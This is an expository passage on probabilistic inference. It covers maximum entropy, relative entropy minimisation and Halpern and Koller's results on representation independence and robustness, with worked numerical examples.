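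To see the difference, suppose we recorded many mornings, found the lawn wet on 70% of them, and want to estimate the proportion of nights with rain. We hold fixed the chance of a wet lawn after a rainy night, 0.40/0.45 or about 0.889, and after a dry night, 0.10/0.55 or about 0.182. A starting estimate of 0.45 for rain predicts a wet lawn on half of all mornings. One Jeffrey update raises the estimate to 0.59, which predicts a wet lawn on 59.9% of mornings, and the relative entropy of the record to the prediction falls from 0.082 to 0.022. A second update on the same record raises the estimate to 0.662. Further updates move it towards 0.733, where the prediction matches the record.

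For the person at the misted window, by contrast, 0.59 is final, because they already give a wet lawn probability 0.7 and imposing the constraint again changes nothing. The estimate from the record keeps changing because we restore the fixed chances after every update. *Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map* (2026) describes this repetition as alternating projections between two convex sets of distributions. We can take the first set to be the joint distributions that match the record, and the second to be those with the fixed chances. Only the projection onto the first set is relative entropy minimisation in the sense used here. When we project back onto the second, we hold the first argument of D(p‖q) constant and vary the second argument.

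### Maximum entropy

Jeffrey's formula does not cover a constraint whose events overlap, such as the two forecasts of rain in neighbouring towns, or one that fixes the expected score of a die. The rule covers both. When its prior is uniform over n states, so that q(x) = 1/n, relative entropy becomes

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( n p(x) ) = ln n − H(p),

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is Shannon's entropy. Because ln n doesn't depend on p, the permitted distribution with the least relative entropy is the one with the greatest entropy. This is Jaynes's principle.

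Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, gives the example of a die with an expected score of 5. An expected score is not an event in the space of six outcomes, so we cannot condition on it there. Maximum entropy gives the faces probabilities of 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255 and 0.478. This distribution has entropy 1.367 and relative entropy 0.424 to the uniform prior, which add up to ln 6, or 1.792.

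Conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning work with any prior but only with certain constraints, while maximum entropy can be used with many more constraints but allows only one prior for each state space. If someone considers all six faces of a die equally probable and learns that the roll is even, all three rules apply and give two, four and six a probability of 1/3 each.

### What inference procedures have in common

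Jaynes's maximum entropy principle returns one distribution for the die, whereas entailment keeps every distribution that the constraint allows. Both are inference procedures in Halpern and Koller's sense. Such a procedure takes the set A of distributions that the constraints allow and returns a subset I(A). I(A) may be undefined for some sets, as it is for maximum entropy when the constraint is that one of two states has probability less than 1/2.

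Entailment returns A itself. The logician Jeff Paris had earlier studied the opposite extreme, where the procedure always returns a single distribution.

Halpern and Koller list five properties that every inference procedure has:

- *Reflexivity*: the constraints are among the conclusions, because I(A) lies inside A.
- *Left logical equivalence*: logically equivalent constraints lead to the same conclusions, because they allow the same set A. "Red has probability at least 0.2" and "not red has probability at most 0.8" are interchangeable.
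- *Right weakening*: anything that follows logically from a conclusion is also a conclusion.
- *And*: if two statements are conclusions, so is their conjunction.
- *Consistency*: constraints that some distribution can satisfy never lead to a contradiction, because I(A) is then not empty.

Under left logical equivalence, rewording a premise doesn't change the conclusions, as long as the set of states stays the same. The rule doesn't require an answer reached with two states to agree with one reached with four.

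Under maximum entropy, unlike entailment, a new constraint can remove an old conclusion. With no constraints, the three colours in the bag get probability 1/3 each, but a report that red has probability 0.2 overturns that. Logicians call such reasoning *nonmonotonic*, and Halpern and Koller point out that the five properties listed belong to the core that logicians commonly expect of it.

The five properties don't quite characterise inference procedures. Halpern and Koller construct a counterexample from an event S. When there are no constraints, a reasoner accepts whatever follows from "S has probability at most 1/n" for some whole number n, and in all other cases uses entailment. This satisfies all five properties. The reasoner accepts every one of these bounds, but not that S has probability 0, since no single bound implies it. No inference procedure could behave this way, because any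 distribution that meets all the bounds gives S probability 0, so "S has probability 0" would hold throughout I(A).

We can repair this by strengthening *And* to cover infinitely many conclusions at once, so that whatever they jointly imply is also a conclusion. Halpern and Koller prove that any way of drawing conclusions with this property and the other four comes from some inference procedure. So anyone who accepts these principles is in effect choosing a subset of the permitted distributions, and still has to decide which subset.

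### Sets of priors

Halpern and Koller use relative entropy to make that choice. A *prior function* assigns a set of prior distributions to each state space. Given a constraint, their procedure applies the rule to each prior separately, and the conclusions are whatever holds in all the resulting distributions. With no constraint, the priors stay as they are, and the conclusions are whatever holds under all of them.

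Suppose there are two states, p true and p false, and the prior function supplies three priors, which give p a probability of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The constraint is that p has probability at least 0.6. The prior of 0.5 violates the constraint, so it changes to the closest permitted value, 0.6, at a relative entropy of 0.020. The other two already satisfy the constraint, so they stay the same. The results are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so one can conclude that p has probability at most 0.9, which the constraint alone does not imply.

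Relative entropy minimisation adjusts the prior of 0.5 to meet the constraint rather than discarding it. If the constraint were "at least 0.95", all three priors would violate it, and discarding them would leave none. Minimisation would move all three to 0.95, and the conclusion would be that p has probability exactly 0.95.

If the set of priors contains every distribution on the state space, the procedure is entailment. Every result satisfies the constraint, so it lies in the permitted set A. Every member of A is also a result, because it is a prior that already satisfies the constraint and the rule leaves it unchanged. The set of results is therefore exactly A. This holds even for a constraint such as "less than 1/2", where some priors have no closest permitted distribution, because the members of A are still priors and the rule still returns them unchanged.

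Halpern and Koller also consider a slightly smaller set, the *non-extreme* priors, which give every event a probability strictly between 0 and 1 unless it is logically certain or impossible. They call the result essential entailment. It differs from entailment only in that it sometimes excludes an endpoint that entailment allows.

The table shows the results for the constraint "p has probability at least 0.6". Each set of priors contains the one above it.

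| Priors for p | Results | Conclusion about the probability of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 alone (maximum entropy) | 0.6 | Exactly 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.7 | At least 0.6 and at most 0.7 |
| 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 | At least 0.6 and at most 0.9 |
| All values strictly between 0 and 1 (essential entailment) | All values from 0.6 up to, but not including, 1 | At least 0.6 and less than 1 |
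| All values from 0 to 1 (entailment) | All values from 0.6 to 1 | At least 0.6 |

Adding a prior to the set can add results but never remove any, so it can only weaken the conclusions. Two sets of priors that don't overlap may lead to incompatible conclusions. A single prior of 0.5 gives exactly 0.6 here, and a single prior of 0.7 gives exactly 0.7.

The same range of answers appears for red birds, about which entailment gave no conclusion. Suppose the state space contains only birds, and each state records whether a bird is red and whether it flies. The constraint is that a bird flies with probability at least 0.9. A uniform prior gives each of the four states 0.25. The rule raises the probability of flying to 0.9 and keeps half the flying birds and half the flightless birds red, so red birds also fly with probability 0.9. A second prior gives 0.1 to red birds that fly, 0.4 to red birds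 that don't, 0.4 to other birds that fly and 0.1 to other birds that don't. The rule again raises the probability of flying from 0.5 to 0.9, but red birds now fly with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If the set contains both priors, we can conclude only that red birds fly with probability between 0.69 and 0.9.

If the set contains only priors that make colour and flight independent, the procedure gives red birds a probability of at least 0.9 of flying. If it contains every prior, the procedure is entailment again, and the red birds may all be among the exceptions.

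## Does the answer change when the same situation is described differently?

Under maximum entropy, the answer often changes with the description. Halpern and Koller give an example in which we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. If our description only distinguishes colourful objects from colourless ones, there are two states, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose "colourful" means "red or blue or green", and we describe an object by saying whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green. These three yes-or-no answers give eight possible states, and the object is colourless in only one of them. Maximum entropy gives each state a probability of 1/8, so the probability of "colourful" is 7/8.

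The count of eight includes objects that are red and blue at once, such as a striped ball. If an object can have at most one of the colours, only four states remain (red, blue, green and colourless), and the probability of "colourful" is 3/4. Listing all eight states and then conditioning on "at most one colour" gives the same result, because conditioning a uniform distribution leaves the remaining states equally probable.

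The second example starts from the information that half of all birds fly. The propositions "bird" and "flies" give four states: flying birds, flightless birds, flying things that are not birds, and flightless things that are not birds. The constraint is that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is 1/2. The same information can be described with the propositions "bird" and "flying bird", which do not distinguish a bat from a stone. This gives three states: flying birds, flightless birds and everything else. The constraint is again that half the birds are flying birds. Maximum entropy makes the probability that something is a bird 1/2 in the first description and 2/3 in the second.

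The constraint changes nothing in either version, because half the birds already fly under both uniform distributions. The values 1/2 and 2/3 are therefore just the shares of the states that contain birds.

Critics had often used examples like these against maximum entropy. But according to Halpern and Koller, almost nobody apart from the philosopher Wesley Salmon and the logician Jeff Paris had tried to define precisely what a change of description is. Without such a definition, we can't tell whether the problem comes from relative entropy, the uniform prior or the particular pairs of descriptions.

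### Translating events

Halpern and Koller represent a change of description as an *embedding*, which translates each event in one state space, X, into an event in another, Y, and preserves "or" and "not". The translation of "S or T" is the union of the translations of S and T, and the translation of "not S" is everything in Y outside the translation of S. An embedding also preserves "and", since "S and T" means the same as "not (not S or not T)".

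For finite state spaces, an embedding assigns each state of X a block of states in Y. The blocks don't overlap, and together they cover Y. An event in X translates to the union of its states' blocks. In the colour example with four states, the block for "colourful" contains red, blue and green, and the block for "colourless" contains only colourless. Here X is the coarse description and Y the fine one. If every block contains a single state, the embedding only renames the states.

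Some translations add information missing from the original description. Suppose someone translates two unrelated propositions, p and q, by the same proposition r. The original description allows p to be true while q is false, but "p and not q" translates to "r and not r", which is impossible, so the translation has made p and q equivalent. Halpern and Koller exclude such cases by requiring an embedding to be *faithful*, which means that one event includes another exactly when its translation includes the other's translation. In terms of blocks, this means that no block is empty. They prove that an embedding is faithful exactly when it preserves entailment, meaning that one constraint entails another if and only if the translation of the first entails the translation of the second.

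In the bird example, the natural translation takes "bird" to "bird" and "flying bird" to "bird and flies". If we treat "bird" and "flying bird" as propositions that can each be true or false, they have four combinations, including a flying bird that is not a bird. That state translates to "flies, and is a bird, and is not a bird", which is an empty block, so the embedding is not faithful. The problem is in the list of states, since nobody who understands the words would consider a flying bird that isn't a bird possible. If we remove that state, the embedding is faithful, because the other three all have non-empty blocks. Flying birds and flightless birds each go to the state with the same description, and "not a bird" goes to a block of two states, the flying and the flightless things that aren't birds.

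A distribution on X and a distribution on Y *correspond* if every event in X has the same probability as its translation in Y. For finite spaces, this means that each state of X has the same probability as its whole block in Y. Each fine distribution corresponds to exactly one coarse distribution, which we find by adding up the probabilities in each block, but a coarse distribution usually corresponds to infinitely many fine ones. If "colourful" has probability 0.7 in the coarse description, the fine distribution may give 0.5 to red, nothing to blue and 0.2 to green, or divide the 0.7 in any other way.

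We translate a constraint by replacing each event in it with that event's translation. "Colourful has probability at least 0.7" becomes "red or blue or green has probability at least 0.7". A fine distribution satisfies the translated constraint exactly when its coarse counterpart satisfies the original.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose a prior on X and a prior on Y correspond under a faithful embedding. Halpern and Koller prove that if both are updated by minimising relative entropy, the first under any constraint on X and the second under the translation of that constraint, the results also correspond. They call the theorem well known and refer to a 1987 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld.

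The proof uses the split of relative entropy by groups, with the blocks as the groups. Call the coarse prior q and the fine prior r. Let s be any candidate for the new fine distribution, and let p be its coarse counterpart. Writing Yₓ for the block of the coarse state x, we have

D(s‖r) = D(p‖q) + Σ p(x) D( s(·|Yₓ) ‖ r(·|Yₓ) ), summed over the coarse states x.

The part between the blocks is D(p‖q) because s gives the block Yₓ total probability p(x) and, since the priors correspond, r gives it q(x).

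Whether s satisfies the translated constraint depends only on p, the block totals, so we can divide each total within its block however we like. The best division keeps the proportions of the fine prior, which makes the second term zero. We then have to find the permitted p with the least D(p‖q), which is the coarse problem. So as long as the minimum is finite, the closest fine distributions are the closest coarse ones, with the probability of each coarse state spread over its block in the proportions of the fine prior.

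Halpern and Koller's identity splits relative entropy into a term between blocks and a term within blocks, but it is wrong as printed because it omits the weights p(x) from the second term. Suppose the fine prior gives red 0.2, blue 0.2, green 0.1 and colourless 0.5, and a candidate gives them 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The relative entropy between the colourful and colourless blocks is 0.082, and the relative entropy within the colourful block is 0.060. The candidate gives the colourful block probability 0.7, so the second number is multiplied by 0.7 and the total is 0.124, which agrees with the direct calculation. Without the weight, the total would be 0.142. The error does not affect the theorem, because the proof only requires that the second term is never negative and is zero when the proportions inside the blocks stay the same.

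The argument doesn't assume that the constraint set is convex or closed, so the theorem also covers constraints without these properties. Suppose the probability of "colourful" must be at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. A coarse prior of 1/2 gives, as before, a tie between 1/4 and 3/4. The fine prior above also gives a tie, between the distributions (0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.75) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.15, 0.25) over red, blue, green and colourless. If the constraint is instead that "colourful" has probability below 1/2, there is no closest distribution under either description.

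Suppose the constraint is that "colourful" has probability at least 0.7. The coarse prior gives colourful and colourless probability 0.5 each, and the rule changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The first two rows of the table show the same update from the fine prior that corresponds to this coarse prior. The last two rows start from the uniform prior on the four states, which does not correspond to the coarse prior.

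| | Red | Blue | Green | Colourless | Colourful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the constraint | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Uniform prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After the constraint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the corresponding prior, the probability of each colourful state grows by a factor of 1.4, so their total rises from 0.5 to 0.7, as in the coarse description. This total doesn't depend on how the prior divides the 0.5 among the colours. For example, a prior of 0.45 for red, 0.04 for blue and 0.01 for green becomes 0.63, 0.056 and 0.014, which also add up to 0.7.

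The two descriptions also stay in agreement through further updates, as long as both receive the same constraints. The results of the first update correspond, so they can serve as corresponding priors for the second, and the same holds for each later update.

The theorem concerns constraints that the coarse description can express. If someone with the corresponding fine prior learns that red has probability at least 0.3, red rises to 0.3, the other states shrink in proportion, and "colourful" rises to 0.5625. The coarse description has no event for red, so it cannot express this constraint. The closest constraint that someone using the coarse description could accept is that "colourful" has probability at least 0.3. The prior of 0.5 already satisfies this, so it stays at 0.5. The two people end up with different probabilities for "colourful", but they have also received different information.

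### Why maximum entropy gives different answers

With uniform priors on both state spaces, the constraint "colourful has probability at least 0.7" gives "colourful" a probability of 0.7 in the coarse description and 0.75 in the fine one. The theorem does not apply because the two uniform priors assign "colourful" different probabilities even without the constraint. Halpern and Koller conclude that maximum entropy depends on the description only because the uniform prior does.

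The same problem arises when we condition without minimising relative entropy. Suppose the states for the bag are red, blue and green, with a uniform prior, and we learn that the object is not red. Conditioning gives blue a probability of 1/2. If the states were instead red, light blue, dark blue and green, again with a uniform prior, the same information would give blue a probability of 2/3.

The dependence on the list of states matters less when the rule is used to revise existing opinions. A person revising opinions has a probability for each event, whatever vocabulary describes it. If their probability for "colourful" is the sum of their probabilities for red, blue and green, their coarse and fine priors correspond, and the rule gives the same answer with either. If a program instead builds a new uniform prior for every list of states, its answer can change with the list. In *Prior Probabilities*,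 Jaynes (1968) argued that the foundations of decision theory would stay unsatisfactory until somebody resolved the arbitrariness in assigning priors, and presented maximum entropy as one step towards that. The invariance theorem shows that some arbitrariness remains, because the answer still depends on the list of states.

Maximum entropy gives the same answers in a coarse and a fine description exactly when the embedding splits each coarse state into equally many fine ones. Suppose the coarse description X has n states and the fine description Y has m. The uniform priors correspond if each block of fine states has total probability 1/n. Each fine state has probability 1/m, so every block must contain m/n states. When the priors correspond, the theorem guarantees that the answers agree. If the blocks differ in size, the answers differ even without a constraint, because maximum entropy then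 returns the uniform priors.

Renaming the states, so that each old state becomes one new state, is the simplest harmless change. Adding an unrelated distinction is also harmless. Suppose we know that Jaynes's die has an expected score of 4.5, and we also record whether a coin landed heads or tails. There are now twelve states, two for each face. Maximum entropy gives each face the same total probability as before, from 0.054 for the one to 0.347 for the six, and divides it equally between heads and tails.

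Splitting the outcomes unequally changes the probabilities. Someone might record whether the two rows of spots on a six point towards the thrower or run across, but record no orientation for the other faces. There are then seven states, two of them sixes. A uniform prior over these states gives the six a probability of 2/7 instead of 1/6, and imposing the expected score of 4.5 makes it 0.420 instead of 0.347. The reported average is the same, and we have no new reason to think the die favours sixes.

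Some sensible methods fail the test of adding a coin. Halpern and Koller report Paris's finding that this happens with the centre-of-mass rule, which averages all the permitted distributions with equal weight. If "colourful" again has probability at least 0.7, its permitted probabilities in the two-state description are spread evenly from 0.7 to 1, and their average is 0.85. Adding a coin makes four states. Few distributions on four states give almost all the probability to the two colourful ones, so a larger share of the permitted distributions give "colourful" a probability near 0.7, and the average drops to about 0.806. Maximum entropy gives 0.7 with or without the coin.

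Treating all names alike can mean two things, which *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) distinguishes by what happens to the prior. Suppose the prior for the bag is 0.5 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.2 for green, and we exchange the names "red" and "blue". If the prior travels with the objects, the new "blue" has 0.5 and the new "red" has 0.3, and nothing of substance has changed. We could instead require that the same numbers, attached to the same names, remain correct after any exchange of names, which only the uniform prior satisfies. The paper proves that its conditions lead to relative entropy minimisation when the prior is free, and to maximum entropy when this requirement is added. It describes the requirement as the principle of insufficient reason rather than a neutral change of wording.

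This helps explain the colour example. The demand applies to each state space separately, and it forces a uniform prior on both the two-state space and the four-state space. Because both priors are uniform, they assign different probabilities to "colourful".

### Continuous quantities

Halpern and Koller prove their theorem for finite state spaces, but relative entropy has the same property for continuous quantities. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. We can describe a tile by its side x or by its area y = x². Tiles with different sides have different areas, so the two descriptions make the same distinctions.

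For a continuous quantity, a *density* takes the place of the list of probabilities. The probability of a short interval is roughly its length times the density there. Relative entropy becomes an integral:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx.

When we describe a square by its area instead of its side x, an interval of width dx becomes one of width 2x dx. The interval's probability must stay the same, so the density is divided by 2x. This applies to both p and q, so the factor cancels in the ratio p/q. The weight p(x) dx doesn't change either, so the integral is the same in both descriptions. The same cancellation works for any smooth one-to-one change of coordinates.

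Ordinary entropy for a density, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, has only one density in the logarithm, so nothing cancels the factor of 2x. If we know only the range of sizes and maximise the entropy of the side, we get a uniform distribution for the side, so the probability that the side is below 1/2 is 1/2. If we maximise the entropy of the area instead, we get a uniform distribution for the area. A side below 1/2 means an area below 1/4, so the probability is now 1/4.

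| Distribution of tiles | Entropy of the side | Entropy of the area | Probability that the side is below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in side | 0 | −0.307 | 1/2 |
| Uniform in area | −0.193 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each distribution has the higher entropy in its own coordinate, but the relative entropy of the second distribution to the first is 0.193 whether we calculate it from sides or from areas.

Changing the unit of length does not change which distribution has the greatest entropy. Switching from feet to metres multiplies every length by 0.3048, which changes each density by the same factor everywhere. The entropy of every candidate therefore falls by the same amount, about 1.188, and their ranking stays the same. Squaring can change the ranking because it stretches large sides more than small ones. Equal stretching preserves the ranking here, as equal splitting does for finite lists.

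Jaynes dealt with the problem by putting a second density, which he called an "invariant measure", into the formula for continuous entropy. The result is relative entropy with the sign reversed, and the measure takes the place of the prior. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, remark that the measure is needed only because a prior can be flat in one set of coordinates and uneven in another. They derive relative entropy minimisation from four requirements, one of which is that the answer must not depend on the coordinate system.

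Suppose the prior is uniform in the side, and an inspector reports that the side is at least 1/2 with probability 0.7. The rule multiplies the density by 1.4 for sides above 1/2 and by 0.6 for sides below it, so the probability of a side below 1/4 falls from 0.25 to 0.15. If we describe the same situation by the area y, the prior becomes the density 1/(2√y), and the report becomes "the area is at least 1/4 with probability 0.7". The rule applies the same factors of 1.4 and 0.6, so the probability of an area below 1/16, which means a side below 1/4, also falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

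People who have definite opinions already rewrite their priors in this way. Halpern and Koller give the example of someone with a particular distribution in mind for where an object is, who would write it differently in x and y coordinates than in polar coordinates (distance and direction from a centre). If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a round board, the density of its distance from the centre increases in proportion to the distance, because there is more board further out. The dart lands within half the radius with probability 1/4. Someone who switched to polar coordinates and put a uniform density on the distance would get 1/2, because they would have changed their opinion about the dart as well as their coordinates.

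*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024), a primer on statistical mechanics, restates the invariance requirement but questions whether it always applies, since we might expect a change of parameters to affect what a learner learns. That is a fair point about learners who treat equal steps in their chosen parameter as equally important. An engineer who works with areas may have a reason to do this, such as knowing that the machine's settings control area. In relative entropy minimisation, that reason belongs in the prior. If the engineer thinks that areas are uniformly distributed, they can express this prior in either coordinate, and the answers will agree.

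### The constraint needs translating too

Even if we convert the prior correctly, we can still get the constraint wrong. In the tile example, suppose the prior is uniform in the side and we learn that the expected side is 1/2. The prior already has that expected value, so nothing changes. Now suppose that someone who works with areas converts the prior correctly but mistakenly infers that if the expected side is 1/2, the expected area must be 1/4. The expected area under the prior is 1/3, so the rule changes the distribution. It multiplies the density of the side by a factor proportional to exp(−1.053x²), which gives more weight to small tiles. The expected side falls to 0.42, and the probability that a side is below 1/2 rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

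The mistake is to square the expected side to get the expected area. The expected area is the square of the expected side plus the variance of the side, and that variance is zero only if all the tiles are the same size. For sides between 0 and 1, an expected side of 1/2 is compatible with any expected area from 1/4, when every tile has a side of 1/2, to 1/2, when half the tiles have a side of 1 and the other half a side of 0. The correct translation of "the expected side is 1/2" is "the expected square root of the area is 1/2". With that constraint, the area calculation leaves the prior unchanged, just as the side calculation does.

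A constraint on the probability of an event is the same in both descriptions. "The side is at least 1/2" and "the area is at least 1/4" are true of the same tiles, so a constraint on the probability of one is a constraint on the probability of the other. For a constraint on an expected value, the quantity being averaged has to have the same value for each tile in both descriptions. If the machine's operator reports the average side and the warehouse reports the average area, these are two different constraints, and the rule will generally give different answers to them from the same prior.

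## Can any rule of inference be unaffected by every change of description?

Maximum entropy can give different answers for a coarse and a fine description because the uniform priors on the two state spaces need not correspond. Halpern and Koller proved that there is very little room for an inference procedure that draws the same conclusions however finely we divide the possibilities. Their results cover all inference procedures, including those that use neither entropy nor a prior.

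They call an inference procedure *representation independent* if it gives the same conclusions under every faithful embedding. For any constraint and any possible conclusion, the procedure must draw the conclusion from the constraint in one description if and only if it draws the translated conclusion from the translated constraint in the other. Entailment meets this requirement, because faithful embeddings preserve it. Can a procedure meet it and also draw conclusions that the constraint does not entail?

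### The colour argument

Suppose there are no constraints, the only states are colourful and colourless, and a procedure gives "colourful" the probability a. A finer description has the four states red, blue, green and colourless.

One faithful embedding translates "colourful" as "red" and "colourless" as "blue, green or colourless". Neither block is empty, so a representation-independent procedure must give red the same probability, a, that it gives "colourful". Similar embeddings translate "colourful" as "blue" or as "green", so blue and green also have probability a. But the original embedding translates "colourful" as "red, blue or green", so that event must have probability a too. The colours are mutually exclusive, so 3a = a, and therefore a = 0.

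A probability of zero doesn't work either. Another faithful embedding translates "colourful" as the single state colourless and "colourless" as the three colours together. The colourless state would then also have probability zero, and the probabilities of the four states would sum to 0 instead of 1.

A rule that returns a range of probabilities has the same problem. Suppose it concludes only that "colourful" has probability at least 0.1. We can describe the object with eleven exclusive colours and translate "colourful" as each of them in turn. If the rule is unaffected by these translations, every colour has probability at least 0.1, so the total is at least 1.1, which is impossible. The same argument rules out an upper bound on "colourful", because that is a lower bound on "colourless".

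Translating "colourful" as "red" combines two demands that seem harmless separately, though it looks like a trick because the words mean different things. The first demand concerns renaming. If a procedure receives only a list of two states and no constraints, nothing in its input distinguishes "Is it colourful?" from "Is it red?", so it must treat the two questions alike. The second demand, which concerns refinement, is that splitting "not red" into blue, green and colourless must not change the probability of red.

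Maximum entropy meets the demand about renaming but violates the one about refinement. People with settled opinions meet the demand about refinement, because dividing "not red" more finely doesn't change their probability for red. But they usually violate the demand about renaming, because they think an object is more likely to be colourful than red. Representation independence imposes both demands, and the colour argument shows that they conflict.

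### A proof that allows for constraints

The colour argument had no constraint to preserve. When there is a constraint, Halpern and Koller look for many embeddings that all translate it in the same way but whose translations of some other event do not overlap.

Suppose objects are colourful or colourless and also large or small, which makes four states. Given the constraint that "colourful" has probability 0.7, a procedure concludes that "large" has probability at least 0.3. A second description records whether an object is colourful and which of four shelves it came from, which makes eight states. For each shelf, a faithful embedding translates "colourful" as "colourful" and "large" as "from that shelf". The translated constraint is the same for all four embeddings, so a representation-independent procedure must conclude that each shelf has probability at least 0.3. The four probabilities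 would then add up to at least 1.2, which is impossible.

We can make the lower bound smaller just by adding shelves. The argument works whenever the event can either occur or not occur in every case the constraint distinguishes. Here both colourful and colourless objects can be large or small, so we can move "large" from shelf to shelf without changing the constraint.

### What follows from certainty

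Halpern and Koller use this argument to prove that, for constraints that only make some event certain, every representation-independent procedure is *essentially entailment*. Whenever such a procedure concludes that an event's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the constraint already entails that it lies between them or equals one of them. So if the constraint alone allows any probability from 0 to 1, the procedure can exclude exactly 0 and exactly 1, but it cannot narrow the range further.

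If we are certain of an event T, any event that T guarantees has probability 1 and any event that T excludes has probability 0. The most we can conclude about any other event is that its probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

This is more restrictive than it sounds, because we can be certain of statistics. Suppose our colleague has counted the objects in the bag, and we are certain that nine of the ten are red. If someone then draws one, most people would give a probability of 0.9 that it is red. But the count doesn't settle whether the drawn object is red, so a representation-independent procedure can't even conclude that the probability is above 0.01. Halpern and Koller point out that their theorem also applies to statements such as "90% of birds fly", read as a claim about how many of the existing birds fly.

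### Default independence

Maximum entropy treats two matters as probabilistically independent when no constraint connects them. Halpern and Koller define a weak form of this property, *minimal default independence*, which requires that if the constraint concerns only one matter, any event about that matter is independent of any event about another. Shore and Johnson derive the rule from conditions that include a stronger requirement. Entailment does not satisfy even the weak form, because it leaves open the possibility that the two matters are connected.

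Halpern and Koller prove that no procedure with minimal default independence is representation independent, provided that it can handle constraints that put an event's probability between two bounds. Their proof needs a constraint of this kind. Suppose that rain tomorrow has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and that we know nothing about a bent coin. Call it a match if there is rain and the coin lands heads, or no rain and the coin lands tails. If rain has probability a and heads has probability b, independence gives a match the probability

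ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The probability of a match is an average of a and 1 − a, with weights b and 1 − b. Both a and 1 − a are between 1/3 and 2/3, so it is too, whatever the coin is like. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, for example, it is 0.42.

The shelf argument now applies if we replace the coin with a record of which of four shelves an object came from. For each shelf, one faithful embedding keeps "rain" as "rain" and translates "match" as "from that shelf". Each shelf must therefore have probability at least 1/3, so the total is at least 4/3, which is impossible.

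Without the constraint on rain, a could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of a match could be too, and there would be no bound to multiply. The theorem about certainties therefore does not already settle the matter, because a procedure could assume independence everywhere and still leave the probability of every event open.

Suppose that a procedure conditions on anything learned for certain, and that news about unconnected matters never changes its answers. Learning that the coin landed heads would then not change the probability of rain, which means that rain and heads are independent. So the theorem also implies that no such procedure can be representation independent.

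### Two procedures that pass the test

A representation-independent rule of inference can sometimes support conclusions that the premises don't entail. Halpern and Koller describe two such rules, though neither is practically useful.

Under the first procedure, when we are certain of an event and know nothing else, we conclude that every event this leaves open has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For any other constraint, we conclude only what the constraint entails. With no information at all, we conclude that the probability of rain is neither 0 nor 1. If we then learn that it is at least 0.6, we can no longer rule out 1. The procedure works only if we can list the states one by one, perhaps in an endless list, because in a larger state space not every state can have positive probability.

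In the second procedure, we conclude only what the constraint entails, with one exception. If the constraint is exactly that some event has probability at least 1/4, we conclude that its probability is at least 1/3. A faithful embedding turns a constraint of this form into another of the same form, so the procedure is representation independent on finite state spaces. The shelf argument doesn't apply, because the conclusion is about the same event as the constraint, so translating the event differently changes the constraint too. But stronger information can give a weaker conclusion. If we learn that the event has probability at least 0.3, we can conclude only that, although the weaker constraint of 1/4 let us conclude at least 1/3.

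### Robustness

Halpern and Koller also study a stronger requirement, their first attempt to define insensitivity to description. We can combine two descriptions in a state space whose states are pairs, instead of translating one into the other. We then add a constraint that links them, such as "an object is colourful exactly when it is red, blue or green". The linking constraint is uninformative about the first description if it excludes none of the distributions over that description that the original constraint allows. A procedure is *robust* if adding an uninformative linking constraint never changes its conclusions about the first description.

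Halpern and Koller (2004) prove that every robust procedure is essentially entailment for all constraints, not just for certainties. The theorem assumes that the procedure can handle bounds on the probability of an event, can handle two constraints together if it can handle each alone, and still works when we add detail to the state space. Some robust procedures differ slightly from entailment, for example by concluding "more than 0.6" where entailment gives "at least 0.6".

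The proof can be illustrated with the peculiar procedure that goes from 1/4 to 1/3, applied to the probability of rain in a town. Suppose there are sixteen towns, each with a probability of rain of at least 1/4, and add the linking constraint that exactly five will have rain. This constraint is uninformative in the defined sense about any single town, whose probability of rain can still be anything from 1/4 to 1. Even if one town is certain to have rain, the other fifteen can each have probability 4/15, or about 0.267, which is above 1/4. A robust procedure must therefore still conclude that each town has probability at least 1/3. The sixteen probabilities would then add up to at least 5.33, but they must add up to 5, the expected number of towns with rain.

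Halpern and Koller's general proof uses the same kind of count. If a procedure concludes more than the constraint entails, we can choose a number of copies and a number of successes so that the conclusion cannot hold for all the copies at once.

I doubt many people would accept robustness after seeing this example. Someone who hears that exactly five of sixteen towns will have rain, and can't tell the towns apart, will naturally give each a probability of 5/16. Maximum entropy does the same, though without the link it gives each town 1/2. The link is uninformative only if we judge it by what it logically rules out for each town separately.

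Under mild assumptions, every robust procedure is representation independent, but the peculiar procedure shows that a representation-independent procedure need not be robust. Halpern and Koller originally overlooked this, and claimed in a 1995 conference paper that any representation-independent procedure with a weak irrelevance property is essentially entailment for all constraints. Manfred Jaeger disproved the claim in 1996 with a counterexample similar to the peculiar procedure. Halpern and Koller acknowledge the error in a footnote to their 2004 paper and write that they seem to need "the full strength of robustness". The abstract of that paper still contains a sentence close to the old claim, so the theorems are more reliable than the abstract on this point.

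### Jaeger's method

Jaeger also found a general way to make an inference procedure representation independent. *Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) reviews this method and its drawbacks. Given a constraint, we find the coarsest grouping of the states such that the total probabilities of the groups determine whether a distribution satisfies the constraint. We then apply the chosen procedure, such as maximum entropy, to the groups as if they were the states, and conclude nothing about how the probability is divided within each group.

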